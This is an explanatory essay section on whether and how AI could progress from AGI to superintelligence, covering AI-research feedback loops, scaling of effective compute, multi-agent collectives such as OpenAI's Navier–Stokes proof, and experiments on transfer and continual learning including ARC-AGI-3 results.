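Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each gain in AI capability must increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of one has gone with a doubling of the other. The threshold is therefore a doubling of research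 effort for every 4.5 points of capability, or roughly 15 percent per point.

They then compare this threshold with the gains so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. If AI now makes research staff four times as productive, productivity has risen by about 9 percent per point. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, and is probably too high. On this estimate, the feedback wasn't strong enough to sustain itself over the period as a whole.

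The gain per point may have been higher recently than the average, however. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the threshold could be rising too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than efficiency, each doubling of effort yields less than it used to, and the threshold would be above 15 percent per point.

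An acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process and not others. For instance, if the software that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half the maximum possible speed, AI can at most double it, and progress then depends on the parts AI hasn't improved. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI optimize its own training from the broad abilities that are useful elsewhere. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could rapidly become cheaper to train and better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, while improving slowly at everything else.

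That alone would not be ASI. A narrow system might still lead to ASI if, while trying to score well on benchmarks, it discovered a method that let AI learn new subjects from very little data and keep learning after training. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spillovers possible, but their equations do not guarantee them.

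## Whether more computing power would be enough

Models of an intelligence explosion often hold hardware fixed, to isolate what AI researchers could achieve through better software. In practice, companies keep buying more and better chips. Superintelligence might therefore come from larger AI models, or more copies of them, even if AI never becomes very good at AI research.

Genewein and colleagues count scaling as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI:

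1. Developers keep increasing computing power, data and the size of models.
2. Researchers find a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or way of training.
3. Many AGIs form a collective that is far more capable than any one of them.
4. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which is recursive self-improvement.

These can happen at the same time, and progress on one can speed up the others. Scaling is the easiest to forecast because it has a long record, while future inventions have no past trend to extrapolate.

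Their threshold for ASI is high. In about a year, the system must outdo what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years with 2010 technology. With 20,000 experts, that would be 200,000 years of expert work. The system can be a collective, so a million copies of one model would count as a single ASI if they met the threshold together.

The time limit can't apply strictly to every task. Genewein and colleagues themselves point out that living organisms, economies and the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. Even if an ASI designs a study that follows patients for ten years, the full results will still take ten years.

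### How fast effective compute is growing

The estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year rests on three factors with records of different lengths. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while the figure of 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware spending covers only about the last decade.

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much computing power newer programs need to match an earlier result, such as the accuracy that the neural network AlexNet reached on a collection of labeled photographs in 2012. The computing power needed has fallen about threefold a year. A newer estimate, based on many benchmarks, is about sixfold a year.

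Genewein and colleagues warn that the true growth rate could be much higher or lower than tenfold, and over ten years even a small difference becomes enormous:

| Assumption | Hardware | Spending | Algorithms | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11.25 | 32 billion |
| Faster progress in algorithms | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
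| Spending stops growing | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 million |

Rounding 11.25 down to 10 shrinks the ten-year total by a factor of three. The factors also affect each other. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on models getting larger. If spending stopped growing, progress in algorithms might therefore slow down too, and 3.4 million could be too high.

### What more computing power buys

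The best evidence that scaling works comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A typical scaling law has the form

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. The error measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If b is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by 11 percent, and a ten-billion-fold increase cuts it by 68 percent.

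According to Genewein and colleagues, such formulas have predicted the performance of much larger models of the same family remarkably well, though simple versions have failed in other settings. The formulas also hold only if developers increase everything, including training data, in proportion. For example, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained on too little data for their size.

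Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error, but not what the model can do. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, although this may be partly due to how researchers score them. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a larger model raises the chance of getting each step right from 80 to 95 percent. The chance of getting all ten right then rises from 11 to 60 percent. A forecaster who looked only at completed tasks would miss the steady improvement in the individual steps. The prediction error could also keep falling while an ability that matters for ASI hardly improves.

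### The theoretical case for scaling

One argument that computing power could be enough in principle is based on AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, giving shorter programs more weight, and discards those that its observations contradict. It then chooses the actions that lead to the most reward on average across the remaining programs, over as long a period as its designer specifies. It explores only when it expects what it learns to bring at least as much reward as it gives up by exploring.

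AIXI is incomputable, but researchers have devised computable approximations that are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. In theory, then, faster computers would be enough to reach ASI and beyond, without any new ideas.

More computing power improves the simplest approximations only slowly. An agent that tries every program up to a certain length has about twice as many programs to try for each bit added to that length. If computing power grew tenfold every year for ten years, it would be ten billion times greater, which is about 2^33. If every program got the same running time, the agent could then consider programs only 33 bits longer, or about four letters of ordinary text.

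Genewein and colleagues see a more practical connection between AIXI and today's models. A network that learns to predict a huge variety of text has to find patterns that compress it, which makes pretraining a limited approximation of how AIXI predicts. Reinforcement learning or scaffolding could then add the planning. This gives some reason to think the present approach can produce much more capable models, but the researchers call the argument incomplete, and nobody knows how closely real models follow this recipe. Even if models do follow it, the theory doesn't determine how much computing power they would need to reach ASI.

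### Why brute force fails in practice

Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a player has 30 legal moves in a typical position, a program that examines every possibility has to do 30 times as much work to look one move further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Ten billion times as much computing power would let it look fewer than seven moves further.

Strong chess programs avoid most of this work. They ignore lines of play that look bad and estimate how good a position is without playing the game to the end. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* shows how much these methods help. Its author limited Stockfish 8, which has an Elo rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions, to the computing power of a 1997 desktop computer. The program still played at around 3,000, well above any human. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world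 champion Garry Kasparov. The author estimates that Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a desktop processor from 1994.

Better search therefore made up for the lack of a supercomputer. But more computing power also raised the same program's rating by about 400 points, which multiplies its odds of winning by ten. Stockfish's developers had modern computers to test their ideas on, so probably no one could have written the program in 1994.

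Assumptions that make a search efficient on a slow computer can limit it on a faster one. Suppose a chess program never considers moves that give up its queen for a lesser piece. This rule is excellent on a slow computer, because such moves are nearly always mistakes and the program can use the time to look further ahead elsewhere. But it also prevents the program from ever finding a good queen sacrifice, however fast the computer is. A rule that only made the program examine such moves last would do less damage, since a fast enough computer would eventually get to them.

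Language models have both hard assumptions, such as a limit on how much text they can take in at once, and soft ones, such as a preference for patterns that are common in the training data. Genewein and colleagues expect models that learn their assumptions from broad data to benefit from scaling for longer than models with narrow, built-in ones. But they expect the returns to diminish at some point, after which the design has to change. The performance of current models also levels off fairly quickly as they use more test-time compute on a problem.

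### Many copies of one system

If individual models plateau near the human level while effective compute keeps growing, their owners could still run more of them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become more than 15 million in three years. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, would not amount to ASI.

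This argument is unconvincing if an AGI is only as good as the median human. ASI is measured against experts, and 20,000 people of average mathematical ability would not prove a theorem that the best mathematicians have failed to prove, however well they cooperated. The argument is more convincing for the AGI that Genewein and colleagues expect to come first, which is already superhuman at many tasks. A large group of such systems could well outperform human organizations at those tasks, but it might remain unimpressive at others, and ASI has to be better at virtually everything.

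Running the copies faster doesn't necessarily help with this. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and asks whether the members of a virtual society could notice an explosion if everything around them sped up equally. Outsiders would notice, because the society would finish its work sooner. A group that runs ten times faster could meet the time limit in DeepMind's threshold, but only on problems it would eventually have solved at its original speed.

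Digital workers do have advantages in cooperation. In human organizations, information passes through layers of managers because no one can talk to thousands of people a day. An AGI chief executive could come close to talking with every employee. But if the employees are all copies of one model, like the many copies of Ava, they may share blind spots. If one of them accepts a mistaken idea, the rest may accept it too.

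The benefit of adding more agents also depends on the type of problem. Ten thousand agents can test ten thousand chemical compounds at once, but if each step of an argument depends on the one before it, most of the agents will have nothing to do. Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how a group's performance grows with its size for different tasks and forms of organization.

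### The Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 is a rare example of what a large collective can do. The equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that the equations do allow this. For any positive viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), the paper constructs a flow that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

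OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found the proof. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others.

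The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. To solve the problem, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

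The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work he and Levent Alpöge did using its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. That is far less than the 200,000 years of work in the ASI threshold of 20,000 experts working for a decade, but an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. It makes more sense to ask whether the experts would have solved the problem.

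Experts with only the knowledge of 2010 might have solved Navier–Stokes. No one has ever organized tens of thousands of mathematicians to work on it, and a much smaller number had made a lot of progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's proof relies heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or layers, into one that reaches infinite speed. By 2023 they had done this for fluids without viscosity, but the combined outside force wasn't smooth, and the remaining difficulty was to make it smooth. The experts limited to 2010 knowledge would have had to invent the method first, but they would also have had ten years and thousands of colleagues.

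The result also doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI has not reported what a single agent, or a hundred, would have achieved with the same total computing power. The agents also switched to an improved version of the model partway through, and people decided where to direct the effort. A much smaller group of 100 agents solved the earlier problem, which suggests that a group of that size can sometimes be enough.

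Even if the agents outperformed the imaginary experts on this problem, it would be one problem in one field. Mathematics suits large groups of agents unusually well, because they can try many approaches in parallel and a computer can check the final proof. It is much harder to tell whether a business strategy or a theory of history is right, and a group of agents could waste its effort on a bad one. The Navier–Stokes result also doesn't show how often the agents succeed in mathematics. OpenAI started on several famous problems and moved its agents to the one that looked most promising, so they neither solved the others nor fully attempted them.

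### How long AI took to pass people at chess and Go

Games have the longest records of AI passing through the human range of performance. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that this took about 49 years in chess. The first complete chess program, from 1957, may have had an Elo rating of about 800, which is typical of a beginner. An average player has a rating of about 1,500 and a professional 2,200. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any person before or since. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

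Progress continued at about the same pace after that. Programs gained an average of 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best one was rated 3,558. The early figures are uncertain, since AI Impacts, a research project, could not find the original source for the rating of 800. But there is no sign that progress slowed when chess programs reached the level of the best humans.

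Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from human beginner level to beating the best human player, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They were better than beginners by 1987, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version was winning 89 out of 100 games against the one that beat Ke. It had learned entirely by playing against itself, so the quality of human games didn't limit what it could learn.

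The two games support the view that the human level is not special. They also show that the human range can be wide, because decades passed between programs beating beginners and beating champions. If general intelligence were similar, an AI at the level of the median human could still be far below the best experts. It is far from certain that general intelligence is similar, however. A chess program's rating measures its level at one task, and no rating, however high, would make it an AGI or an ASI. The timing also depended on how many people worked on these programs and how much they could spend, and both are very different in AI today.

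### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A measure of progress for general models has to cover many tasks and stay useful as the models improve. The research group Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining benchmarks into a single scale. Results from models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark show how much harder the newer one is, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

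GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Other models improved by only 6 points a year.

Progress became more than twice as fast when developers found a new way to train models and to use test-time compute, which produced reasoning models. Other models could also have used the growing supply of chips, so the supply alone doesn't explain why reasoning models improved so much faster. But the comparison is imperfect, because reasoning models use a lot of computing power themselves, and companies may have put less effort into other models once they saw what reasoning could do.

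The index can't be used to locate AGI or ASI because none of its scores corresponds to either. The scale has no natural zero, and Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score therefore shows how a model compares with other models. The best score has risen in a straight line while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. That doesn't by itself show diminishing returns, since the same results could form an exponential curve on a different scale.

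Adding people to the index would only partly solve this. Many people are good at visual puzzles that are hard for models and bad at specialist science questions that are easy for models, so the human score would depend on the mix of benchmarks. A single number also hides weaknesses. A model could keep gaining 14 points a year by improving at mathematics and programming and still be unable to remember what it did last month.

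### Limits of data, money, energy and hardware

These trends all depend on resources that might run out. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI examined the likely bottlenecks in computing power, electricity and data, and concluded that developers could probably overcome each of them until 2030. Genewein and colleagues also think that growth could continue at least until the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. Both forecasts are less informative about the 2030s, when some of the limits become much more serious.

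Good text for pretraining may run out first. Genewein and colleagues cite a forecast that this will happen later this decade. Developers can have models write more text, but a model trained on unfiltered output from earlier models may get worse. It works better if a model spends extra computing power on improving its output before the next model learns from it. For example, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose those moves without searching. More computing power can therefore replace missing data in any field with a good simulator or a reliable way to check answers. In other fields, a shortage of data could persist no matter how much computing power is available.

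Money is a harder limit in the long run. If spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises about 9,500-fold in ten years. An industry that began by spending $100 billion a year would then be spending more than $950 trillion, several times what the world now produces in a year. AI might speed up economic growth and so help pay for this, but the extra growth would have to be extraordinary. The ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute is therefore very unlikely within a decade unless algorithms or hardware improve much faster than they have so far.

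Some progress would continue even if spending grew more slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least a factor of four every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the Navier–Stokes proof cost $5 million to find, a comparable effort would cost about $5 after ten years. Falling costs would help the collective pathway most, because huge numbers of today's agents would become affordable even if nobody could pay to train a much larger model. However, more advanced models might use so much more computing power that the cost of the most difficult work would hardly fall.

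Data centers also need electricity, land, water and rare minerals, and the public may object to the environmental damage. More efficient chips and algorithms reduce the energy needed for each calculation, but total consumption can still rise if people respond by running more AI. Some companies have proposed putting data centers in orbit. Genewein and colleagues point out that rocket emissions could harm the ozone layer and that crowded orbits make collisions more likely.

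Finally, even fast chips can spend much of their time waiting for data. A large model runs on thousands of chips, which have to fetch numbers from memory and send results to each other. As models grow, moving data can take longer than the calculations, and each additional chip then contributes less. Engineers can respond with faster connections or with designs that need less calculation. A "mixture of experts" model, for instance, can have a trillion weights but use only some of them for each word.

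Better chips also take more and more research. Bloom and colleagues estimated that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep chips improving at their traditional rate. Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI could do this research, effective compute would grow enough in little more than a year to run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost. The AI researchers would still have to wait for factories to make the chips and for experiments to finish.

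## Experiments on transfer and on learning after training

An AI that keeps improving at mathematics and programming becomes an ASI only if it also becomes better than people at nearly everything else. Developers could train it for each kind of task separately, but they would need data and a way to score the results for each one. Training on one task sometimes improves performance on another or makes the other faster to learn. Researchers call this transfer. The more transfer there is, the fewer kinds of task developers have to train for separately.

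An ASI would probably also have to keep learning after training, because a year-long research project builds on what the researchers found in earlier months. Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge or skills after training without losing the old ones.

### How to measure transfer

One way to measure transfer is to count the trials a system needs to learn a new task. Suppose an untrained system needs 200 trials to learn task B, and an identical system that has already learned task A needs only 80. Learning A has saved 120 trials, or 60 percent. If the second system had needed 250 trials, the transfer would have been negative, because learning A made B harder to learn.

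Positive transfer doesn't always reduce the total amount of training. If A took 500 trials, the second system needed 580 in total to learn both tasks, whereas learning B alone takes 200. But if A helps just as much with ten tasks like B, learning A and all ten takes 1,300 trials, compared with 2,000 for learning the ten without A.

In most experiments on language models, researchers instead train a model on one subject and compare its scores on other subjects before and after. But it is hard to be sure that the other subjects are new to the model. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues studied transfer to mathematics in a model trained only on logic puzzles after pretraining. Pretraining usually includes plenty of mathematics, so the puzzles may only help the model use what it has already learned.

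### Fixed weights and forgetting

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can still use new information in the text it receives, so a user can explain an invented card game and then play it with the model. But playing the game doesn't change the weights, so the next user has to explain the rules again. Scaffolding can save notes and add them to later conversations, but this only helps if the model finds the right note and the note fits in its context window.

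Developers could update the weights after every conversation instead. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys skills the network already had. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, multiplies each of two inputs by one of them, and adds the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. If both weights start at 0, training raises them equally until each is 1, and the network answers correctly.

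In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right answer is 0. The network answers 1, so training lowers the first weight to 0. It doesn't change the second weight, since that weight had no effect on the answer. The network now gets B right, but it answers 1 on task A, where it used to answer 2.

The network could have done both tasks, because weights of 0 and 2 solve both. Training on B alone didn't reach those weights because it didn't penalize mistakes on A. Alternating between the tasks would have reached them, and developers can protect what a real model has learned in much the same way, by mixing old material into new training. For a large model, this is too expensive to repeat after every conversation.

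Some systems do change their weights while they work. In test-time training, a network trains briefly on the examples that come with a problem before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing ARC Prize's newest benchmark, describes this as a breakthrough in the foundation's 2024 competition. That competition used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Test-time training reached a score of 53.5 percent. The winners of the 2025 competition also used it on the harder ARC-AGI-2, with a model of only 4 billion weights. These results show that a model can usefully learn after its main training. But the competitions scored only the puzzles, so they didn't test whether the systems forgot other things they had learned.

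### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured transfer and forgetting in the same experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and another by supervised learning, to reproduce long, correct solutions written by a larger model. The scores below are percentages.

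| Test | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
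| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the supervised copy forgot a great deal. Its score for following instructions fell by 27 points, though the training wasn't meant to change that skill. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all 12 tests in the study. It had learned from its own attempts, and its word probabilities had changed less than the supervised copy's, which may be why it kept its other skills.

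Huan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics needn't damage other abilities, but weaker evidence that it improves them much. They calculate a transferability index, which is the average percentage gain on other tasks divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 29.3 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of that came from CoQA, where the original model scored only 10. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5 percent. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in the expected form, and practice with mathematics problems may simply have taught it to do so. The larger gain in programming may be real transfer, though programming has a lot in common with mathematics.

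Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning across sizes and designs. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It compares open models with their originals and also trains models on single subjects. In both cases, reinforcement learning brought large gains on tasks similar to the training data, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could disappear where a subject required a different pattern of reasoning. Together, the two studies suggest that training a model to prove theorems will probably make it somewhat better at programming, but may not make it better at negotiating.

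### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning during use more directly. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which shapes matter or how to win, so it has to find out by trying. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so knowledge from books helps little. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so an agent that forgets those rules has to work them out again.

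ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

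ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the agent took, and squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions, an agent that took 20 gets 25 percent for that level, and one that took 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and the credit for using fewer actions than the person is limited. An agent that solves every level slowly can therefore get a low score.

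Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5 percent when the benchmark launched in March 2026, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent by December, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize tested all these models with its standard setup, so the newer ones were much better at learning the games without any special memory.

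Some of this may be narrow transfer from training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

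The evidence of such training is stronger for the earlier ARC puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. ARC Prize now keeps most of its games private and makes them different from the public ones. That rules out memorizing the answers, but developers can still make thousands of games that require similar skills and train models on those.

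### What better memory changed

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI examined the attempts of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it found that the model was working out the game afresh on every turn. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarized old material (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much.

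ARC Prize later tested newer models with both kinds of setup:

| Model and games | Standard setup | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The Sol figures are from OpenAI's own test. GPT-6 Astra's two scores are its best with each setup, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, ARC Prize measured 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 98.6 percent with the memory features. At the low setting, Astra scored 17.5 and 98.0 percent, respectively. Astra therefore did far better with the memory features and little reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup, so test-time compute was a poor substitute for memory.

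It is less clear which part of the memory mattered. Astra's score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent with reasoning set to "none", which should have left hardly any reasoning to keep. Better handling of the game's record may explain much of that gain, but ARC Prize changed this and the retention of reasoning at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects.

Adding memory features to the surrounding software raised the score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, without a larger model or a new architecture. But Sol scored only 38.3 percent with the same features, on games that ARC Prize considers easier than the private ones. The changes OpenAI made between Sol and Astra therefore mattered at least as much as memory did, and outsiders don't know how much of that was scaling.

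An older result shows more clearly that software can help only a model capable of using it. Researchers built a harness, which is software that helps a model take a test, around strategies for a few of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepts general memory settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

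This is still memory for a single game. ARC-AGI-3 measures performance on games an agent has never seen, so it doesn't test whether an agent that has played 50 games learns the 51st faster, or whether it remembers the first a month later. Both would be signs of continual learning. Astra's near-perfect score shows that a model with fixed weights can learn a small world very efficiently and use what it learned for as long as the game lasts.

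When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a full score would not prove AGI. Much of the real world is less predictable than these games, and the goals are less clear. The foundation also wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Faisal reports that the foundation's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

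### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

If learning quickly is what matters, generality might be the wrong goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing AGI as the target with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The paper measures SAI by how quickly it learns new skills. Yann LeCun is one of the paper's four authors. The proposal is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it rejects the word "general" and doesn't take humans as the standard.

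Goldfeder and colleagues think humans seem general only because we don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, but ordinary programs play far better, so by any standard except the human one he is bad at chess. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of them. Their answer is convincing, because a laptop can also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and this doesn't make it good at designing laptops.

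Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems outperform general ones. Training on several tasks at once can cause negative transfer if the tasks compete for the same weights. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. And according to the "no free lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is weak support for their argument, because "every possible problem" includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. Real tasks have language, physics and mathematics in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that learning tasks together can help when they share structure.

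An SAI wouldn't automatically be an ASI. If it could learn any profession in a week but forgot the last one each time, it would never be better than people at everything at once. Its owners could train a separate copy for each profession, and the copies together might meet a definition of ASI that allows collectives. Adaptability could therefore still lead to superintelligence without continual learning, but it would require maintaining a very large number of specialized copies.

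Comparisons of learning speed also depend on the measure used. Astra needed less experience than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, taking about half as many actions, but it cost much more. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted.

### Whether adaptation needs a new design

Goldfeder and colleagues favor two methods for building an SAI. One is self-supervised learning, which trains a network on data without human labels by having it predict some parts of the data from others. The other is LeCun's idea of a world model, which a system can use to try out plans before acting. They think a world model should predict a compact description of a scene and ignore most of the pixels. For example, to plan how to catch a ball, it helps to predict the ball's path but not the movement of every leaf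 behind it.

They criticize language models for accumulating errors. If a model has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and its chance of completing 1,000 is about 0.004 percent. This would be a serious obstacle to long projects if models couldn't recover from mistakes, but a model can correct itself, or a separate program can check its work. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens and ended with a proof that a computer verified, which would have been practically impossible if they could never recover from an error.

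*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) argues against relying on scale for a different reason, which is that scaling lets a model cover more tasks but leaves its structure fixed. A large language model remains a language model even when a decision tree, a simple branching set of rules, would suit the problem better. The network's structure does stay fixed, but the network can write a program that builds the decision tree. When ARC Prize let Astra run code during its games, Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what it saw.

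Astra had in effect built a world model in code. Even without tools, it kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were and how they would respond to each action. This weakens the claim that a language model can't build or use world models. It doesn't refute LeCun's view, because his argument is mainly about the physical world, and a kitchen is far harder to describe in symbols than a small grid with fixed rules.

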